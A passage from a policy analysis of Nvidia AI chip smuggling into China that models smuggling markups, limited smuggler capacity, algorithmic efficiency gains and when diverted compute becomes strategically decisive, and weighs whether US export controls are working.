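Grunewald and Aird estimated that such costs would leave Chinese buyers who used many small shell companies with about 20% less compute per dollar, equivalent to a markup of 1.25. Buyers who used a few large cloud companies as fronts would get only about 3% less. Both estimates were very uncertain.

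Suppose that a, the term for ordinary costs, is 0.25, as it might be for small shell companies. A loss probability of only 10% then produces the same markup of 1.5 as in the base case. Removing enforcement would lower the markup to 1.25 and raise diversion by 20%, rather than by 50% as in the base case. Swamping enforcement therefore increases diversion less when ordinary costs make up more of the markup.

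But fixed costs also help large smugglers. If the average operation doubled in size and a fell from 0.25 to 0.125, the markup would drop from 1.5 to 1.36 with no change in the loss probability. Diversion would rise by about 10%. A growing market could therefore make smuggling cheaper through larger orders, without overwhelming BIS.

### A limited number of capable smugglers

The assumption that anyone can start smuggling at the break-even markup looks doubtful after the price increases of 2026. By June, the price of a B300 server had more than doubled in six months, from about 4 million yuan ($600,000), according to TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026). By November, sellers were asking up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price, according to Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026). *China's tech giants double AI spending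 to $139bn* (2026) cites another listing at nearly $3 million, which it puts at about eight times the US price.

The two reports imply quite different US prices, and asking prices may be well above what buyers pay. But if markups of five to eight times only compensated smugglers for risk, the base-case formula would put the loss probability between 67% and 78%, far higher than anything in the record of seizures and prosecutions suggests.

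A shortage of chips is a better explanation. Even five-year-old A100 servers tripled in price, to as much as $82,000, after a smuggling crackdown and a customs freeze (James, 2026, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*). Many of those servers were presumably in China already, so their sellers no longer faced any risk at the border. The crackdown may still have caused the shortage by stopping smugglers whom others couldn't quickly replace.

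Suppose that smugglers can move at most K units of compute a year. If buyers want more than that at the break-even markup, the price rises until demand equals K:

M = (A · Gᵗ/K)^(1/ε).

In the base case, Chinese companies would want to buy 1.44 million H100e from smugglers in 2026 if smugglers charged the legal price. The suspicious trade that SemiAnalysis found would have been enough to buy about 620,000. Demand would fall to that amount at a markup of 2.3, which is within the range of 2.2–2.9 calculated earlier for B300 servers after the price rise. Both figures are rough, but they fit a market with limited smuggling capacity better than the base case, in which smugglers sell 960,000 H100e at a markup of 1.5.

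In such a market, even doubling the loss probability from 20% to nearly 40% would reduce smugglers' scarcity rent but not the number of chips they sell. Putting a large smuggler out of business would reduce diversion directly, whereas in the base case others would take over its customers. Since two cases account for about 90% of the compute in Epoch AI's database, a few successful prosecutions could reduce diversion more than a broad increase in risk would.

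The high prices also give new smugglers a strong reason to enter, and the November rule may help them find chips. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers began offering thousands of B300s after the rule took effect, including chips meant for data centers that rent to Chinese companies. Every thousand that reached China would add 2,500 H100e. The rule also raises demand from companies that lose their rented chips.

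When smuggling capacity is limited, the leakage share depends on how fast K grows compared with world supply. If the same smugglers moved the same number of chips each year, better chips would still raise K 1.6-fold annually, but the share would fall by 36% a year. To keep the share constant, smugglers would also have to move about 60% more chips each year. They moved an estimated two-thirds more in 2025, but many of that year's newcomers and larger operations have since attracted investigators.

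## When diverted compute becomes strategically decisive

If the enforcement budget grows with the market, the model's base case has smugglers moving 7.7 million H100e in 2029. Whether that would be decisive depends on what the buyers need the compute for. "Decisive" could mean:

- enough compute for one particular capability
- enough to match the leading American companies
- enough to do things the buyers couldn't have done otherwise
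- enough in one place to train a frontier model.

A thousand smuggled chips could be decisive for a weapons designer and make no difference to a company that wants to compete with OpenAI.

### Enough for a given capability

The compute needed to train a model to a given standard falls every year as researchers find better methods. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper hardware and better algorithms. The "access effect" is that a fixed level of performance costs less to reach each year, so more people can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" is that the same spending buys a better model each year.

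In their model, a large investor reaches a new capability first, then a medium-sized company, and eventually an individual. By then, the large investor has reached a more advanced capability.

The access effect makes a constant leak more dangerous over time. H100e figures already account for better chips, so they only need adjusting for better algorithms. If diverted compute grows by a factor of g each year and the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of a, the number of times smuggled chips could produce that capability grows by a factor of g · a each year.

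Estimates of *a* vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 6. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses 3, which means a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024.

Better enforcement therefore delays a given capability by less time than the earlier calculation suggested. Cutting the leakage share by a factor of k delays it by ln k / ln(g · a) years. The table assumes that diverted compute grows 2.5-fold a year.

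| Yearly fall in compute needed | Delay from halving the share | Delay from cutting it tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 months | 2.5 years |
| 2-fold | 5 months | 1.4 years |
| 3-fold | 4 months | 1.1 years |
| 6-fold | 3 months | 10 months |
| 60-fold | Less than 2 months | 5–6 months |

A buyer with a few hundred chips may gain less from better algorithms than the usual estimates imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it measured between 2017 and 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to two innovations that save more compute in larger training runs. One was the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer, and the other was a better balance between model size and training data. The finding relies partly on extrapolation.

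Keeping chips scarce probably wouldn't stop Chinese researchers from finding new methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) cataloged 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers could have made about half of these innovations with no more than eight H100s.

Smuggled chips long ago provided enough compute to pass some important thresholds, including the amount used to train GPT-4. OpenAI released that model in 2023, and according to Pilz and colleagues it was the first whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. If training achieves 40% of that rate, 10²⁵ operations take about 289,000 chip-days. The 2,400 H100s in the $120 million order described earlier could complete them in four months, even with 2023's methods. If the compute needed to reach a given capability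 has fallen threefold a year since then, the same chips could now train a model as capable as GPT-4 in less than a week.

Some capabilities need far less compute. According to Pilz and colleagues, training AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took only 10²⁰ operations. They warn that similar biological tools could help someone develop a bioweapon. One server with eight H100s could train AlphaFold in about nine hours at the same 40% efficiency, and no realistic reduction in smuggling would stop every such server from reaching China.

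### Enough to match the leader

The leaders' compute is growing too. Developers of the largest models have increased their training compute about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At that rate, the largest training runs in 2030 would use roughly 3,000 times as much compute as today's.

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, the chips smuggled into China provided about as much compute as xAI, a leading American developer, had. But xAI had much less compute than OpenAI, which had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. Epoch AI also estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, not counting smuggled chips, and that this share had been falling. Including smuggled chips would raise it to between 8% and 9%.

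A simple formula converts a shortage of compute into a delay. Suppose a follower has a fraction r of the leader's compute, both use the same methods, and the leader's training compute grows by a factor of G each year. The follower then trails by

ln(1/r) / ln(G · a) years.

With G = 5 and a = 3, a company with one-twentieth of the leader's compute would be 13 months behind. With a between 2 and 6, it would be 11 to 16 months behind.

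Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, reportedly told investors something close to this in May 2026. According to iFeng's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a summary of a leaked transcript, he said DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the United States with one-twentieth of the compute. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) gives a lag of six to 18 months for China's AI industry as a whole.

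The transcript may contain errors. Huxiu warns in *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) that speech-recognition software produced it and AI then edited it. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed that it is authentic, according to Feng (2026) in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*. The transcript also puts DeepSeek's compute at about 20,000 H100-class chips, which is closer to one-eightieth of OpenAI's total. With that ratio, the formula would give a lag of about 20 months. Liang may have been comparing only training chips.

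By this formula, doubling a company's compute shortens its lag by only about three months. If every Chinese company lost the same proportion of its compute when smuggled chips disappeared, China as a whole would fall one or two months further behind. A constant leakage share wouldn't narrow the gap.

The formula probably overstates how much compute matters to model quality. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rate China at parity with the G7 countries and their partners in AI models, but rate the G7 side dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. If their rating of AI models is right, Chinese developers have made up for most of their compute shortage in other ways.

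How much a lag matters depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues point out that a small lead can matter a great deal in direct contests such as financial trading. In other tasks, performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better program now has almost no added benefit. If a military application has a similar ceiling, the American lead in it would be temporary.

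Measuring China's lag in months also leaves out how many copies of a model each side can run. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a country's power may come to depend on how many AI chips it has, because AI agents could do the work of a skilled labor force. If China's best agents were as good as America's but China had a tenth of the chips, it could run only about a tenth as many agents. Smuggling would then matter in proportion to the compute it delivered.

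### Enough to change what China could do without it

Smuggled chips look more important when compared with China's other sources of compute. The table's end-of-2025 figures come from ChinaTalk, whose smuggling estimate is lower than Epoch AI's 660,000. The 2026 figures come from several sources.

| H100e available to China | Around the end of 2025 | Added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 880,000 from Huawei alone |
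| Legal imports | 460,000 | 40,000–96,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | About 620,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1 million | Unknown |

A second ChinaTalk analysis checked the 2.8 million total by estimating how much compute China's AI companies would need for their known work. The result was almost the same, though the author said the estimate required a lot of guesswork.

The Huawei figure is Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output, and the smuggling figure is the suspicious trade that SemiAnalysis found, converted at the Supermicro prices. The upper figure for legal imports is based on Nvidia's sales. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $25,000 each, that is 96,000 chips.

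The lower figure is Erich Grunewald's estimate for the mainland. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of the chips each company may buy have to stay outside the mainland, which may explain part of the difference. Nvidia has since stopped these shipments. Colette Kress, who became its interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned in November, didn't explain why or say whether they would resume.

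On these figures, smugglers supplied about 40% of the compute that China added domestically in 2026. Huawei would need eight to nine months to produce as much.

The true share could be much higher or lower. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites estimates from the Institute for Progress that would put Huawei's 2026 output at only 155,000 to 400,000 H100e. Smuggled chips would then make up more than half of what China added. If Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output is right, but only half of the suspicious trade involved smuggled AI chips, they would make up about a quarter.

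Comparing chips by H100e also understates how useful a smuggled Nvidia chip is relative to a Huawei one. Huawei's 910C counts as 0.77 of an H100 on paper, but McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that DeepSeek's researchers found it performed only 60% as well. Half of the chips Huawei planned to make in 2026 have slower memory, so they are suited to processing a user's question but less so to generating the answer.

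Huawei's production depends partly on smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 use high-bandwidth memory that the company stockpiled from abroad or got from smugglers. It expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei has only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, which would make smuggled chips more important.

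Rented chips are the largest unknown. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. Combined with Epoch AI's estimate for smuggled chips and ChinaTalk's for legal and domestic chips, that range means smuggled chips could be 6% to 24% of all the compute available to China. If the November rule cuts off much of the rented compute, smuggled chips' share will rise even if no more chips are smuggled.

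### Enough in one place

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips connected by a fast network, but they don't have to be the newest. As of December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters mainly used Hopper chips, according to the Institute for Progress.

Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was about 80,000 H100e. Huawei's site at Horinger now has about 81,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7% of the largest site's capacity, so the largest site must have about 1.2 million H100e. All the chips smuggled by the end of 2025 would provide just over half of that capacity.

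A Chinese laboratory could build a serious cluster with much less. Buying 40,000 smuggled B300s (5,000 servers) would give it 100,000 H100e, which is more than Horinger has today and about a fifth of the compute that Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved in 2025.

Most known buyers have ordered far fewer chips. According to news reports collected by Epoch AI, one seller said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. An electrical appliance company bought the 2,400 H100s in the $120 million order. The press accounts that link a Megaspeed executive to about 240,000 banned chips suggest much larger purchases, but they don't establish that one company ended up with all the chips.

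Universities and research institutes buy even smaller numbers. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* examined procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million in total. Buyers often included the chips in large orders with many other products, and the sellers were often regional companies with no established right to sell Nvidia's products.

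Some of these institutions have links to the military. Shanghai Maritime University, for example, has supplied a ship design institute owned by a state defense manufacturer. It invited bids for two restricted A800 chips and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely. C4ADS found no direct evidence that the military would use these chips. But the contracts show that even a small order can be useful, since 56 chips are only 0.02% of Epoch AI's estimate of the number smuggled in 2025. A 90% cut in smuggling would still leave 28,000 chips a year, far more than these institutions bought.

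Smugglers can deliver chips in small lots, but a laboratory would have trouble combining them into one large cluster. The chips may be of different generations, and Nvidia wouldn't repair the servers. ChinaTalk says it's unclear how well other engineers could repair them.

Renting avoids these problems, because data centers in Malaysia and elsewhere already have large clusters of the latest chips. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use them for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data between countries. But a training run takes place almost entirely inside the data center, so the distance from China shouldn't matter much. For frontier training, rented chips may therefore be more valuable than the same number of smuggled ones.

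### A thousand buyers or one laboratory

Suppose that smuggled chips always make up 3% of the world's compute, and that world compute grows to 310 million H100e by the end of 2028, as in the earlier projection. At the end of 2025, the smuggled chips would have amounted to 600,000 H100e. The table shows how long a training run of 10²⁵ operations would take if a thousand Chinese buyers shared the chips equally, and if a single laboratory had them all.

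| | Each of a thousand buyers | One laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Compute at the end of 2025 | 600 H100e | 600,000 H100e |
| Time for the training run | 16 months | 12 hours |
| Compute at the end of 2028 | 9,300 H100e | 9.3 million H100e |
| Time for the training run | 1 month | 45 minutes |

At the end of 2025, each of the thousand buyers has 75 eight-chip servers. That is 600 chips, fewer than the roughly 760 H100s at which BIS begins to treat rented compute as significant. Although the leakage share is 3% in both cases, each buyer is about three years behind OpenAI by the lag formula, while the single laboratory is less than five months behind.

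Three years of growth helps the thousand buyers a great deal in absolute terms. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, 9,300 H100e in 2028 can do what 250,000 could in 2025, which is more than the world's largest data center had early that year. Each buyer could then train a model comparable to the best of early 2025, although they might fall short if the gains from better algorithms depend on scale. This would be the most worrying outcome if such models could help someone build a biological weapon.

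The single laboratory fares much worse against its competitors. Its compute grows more than fifteenfold, but if OpenAI's keeps growing fourfold a year, the laboratory would go from five months behind OpenAI to about 11 months behind. It could still train a model far more capable than anything available in 2025, so whether it is better off depends on whether absolute or relative capability matters.

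Once someone has trained a model, it matters much less who owns the chips. Suppose, for illustration, that one H100e can run 40 AI agents at once. The 600,000 H100e could then run 24 million agents, whether they sat in one data center or a thousand. If a thousand small buyers split the chips equally, each could run 24,000 agents, which might be plenty for a military research institute but far too few for an app with 100 million users.

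The thousand buyers of smuggled chips wouldn't need to train a model, because they could run one that a single laboratory had trained on legal or rented chips. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to run, and according to the summary published by Huxiu, Liang plans to do the same with its strongest future models.

The available evidence fits the case of a thousand buyers better, because journalists found 70 to 100 vendors, many of whom sold chips by the dozen or the hundred. But the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases involve far more chips, and nobody has publicly traced most of those to their final users, so a few large companies could have bought most of them.

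### Are the controls working?

Some critics believe smuggling has already defeated the controls. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, argue that Chinese companies can get restricted chips and use better software to make up for weaker ones. Later estimates support part of their case. ChinaTalk estimates that by the end of 2025, China had received almost as much foreign compute from smugglers as from legal sellers.

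But China would probably have bought much more without the controls. According to McGuire, Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China before the controls. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell about 23 million H100e worldwide in 2026, and a fifth of that would be 4.6 million. China's smuggled and licensed chips together come to about 700,000, which is 85% less.

That comparison overstates the effect of the controls, because Chinese companies might not have been able to afford so many chips. At $40,000 per B300, 4.6 million H100e would cost about $74 billion, more than half the total capital spending Moody's forecast for leading Chinese technology companies. Beijing's own import limits also caused some of the drop. But even if Chinese companies had bought only half as many chips, they would have received about three times as much compute from abroad as they did.

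McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the controls are working because the gap between the two countries' chip production is large and growing. He calculates that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips by 2027, it would produce less than half as much compute as Nvidia. Feith also emphasizes the relative gap, because developers with more compute can train larger models and run more experiments.

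Their argument is strong if the aim is to preserve an American lead, but weaker if the aim is to keep a particular capability out of China, since China could have enough compute for that capability however far behind it is. Comparing Huawei with Nvidia also leaves out smuggled and rented chips, which made up about half of the compute available to China at the end of 2025.

Another objection is that better algorithms will make the controls pointless, however well BIS enforces them. Gupta and colleagues point to Tencent, which trained a leading model, Hunyuan-Large, on H20s. But the H20 was legal to export to China at the time, so the example is stronger evidence that the export limit was too permissive than that compute doesn't matter.

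The long-term version of the objection is harder to answer. *The Closing Window* warns that controls on compute would probably become unworkable if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer chip. If a model takes 10,000 H100s to train today and the requirement falls threefold a year, a single H100 would be enough in a little over eight years. At the highest estimate, 60-fold a year, it would take just over two years. Even then, the controls could preserve American companies' lead in the most demanding tasks, because they would benefit from the same algorithmic improvements.

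Chinese chips could also make the controls irrelevant by making smuggled chips unnecessary, though this is unlikely to happen this decade. Chinese chips already run popular AI models and are beginning to train new ones, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. DeepSeek had reportedly received 16,000 Huawei 950 chips by May. But Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. It estimates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

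Chinese developers' own accounts are some of the best evidence that the controls have an effect. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint, including in a December 2025 technical paper. Minutes of the May meeting quote Liang: "The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources" (Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*). In the transcript, he also attributes the talent gap to compute, because researchers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments.

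Liang was speaking to potential investors, so he had a reason to present DeepSeek's problem as one that money could help solve. But he apparently didn't expect the public to hear him. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* that he suspended the fundraising round after his remarks leaked and was frustrated that others had shared them.

In the transcript, Liang considers the software for Chinese chips good enough and production capacity the bottleneck. His remarks help explain why buyers have been willing to pay several times the American price for a smuggled server, but they don't show how much worse the shortage would be without smuggling.
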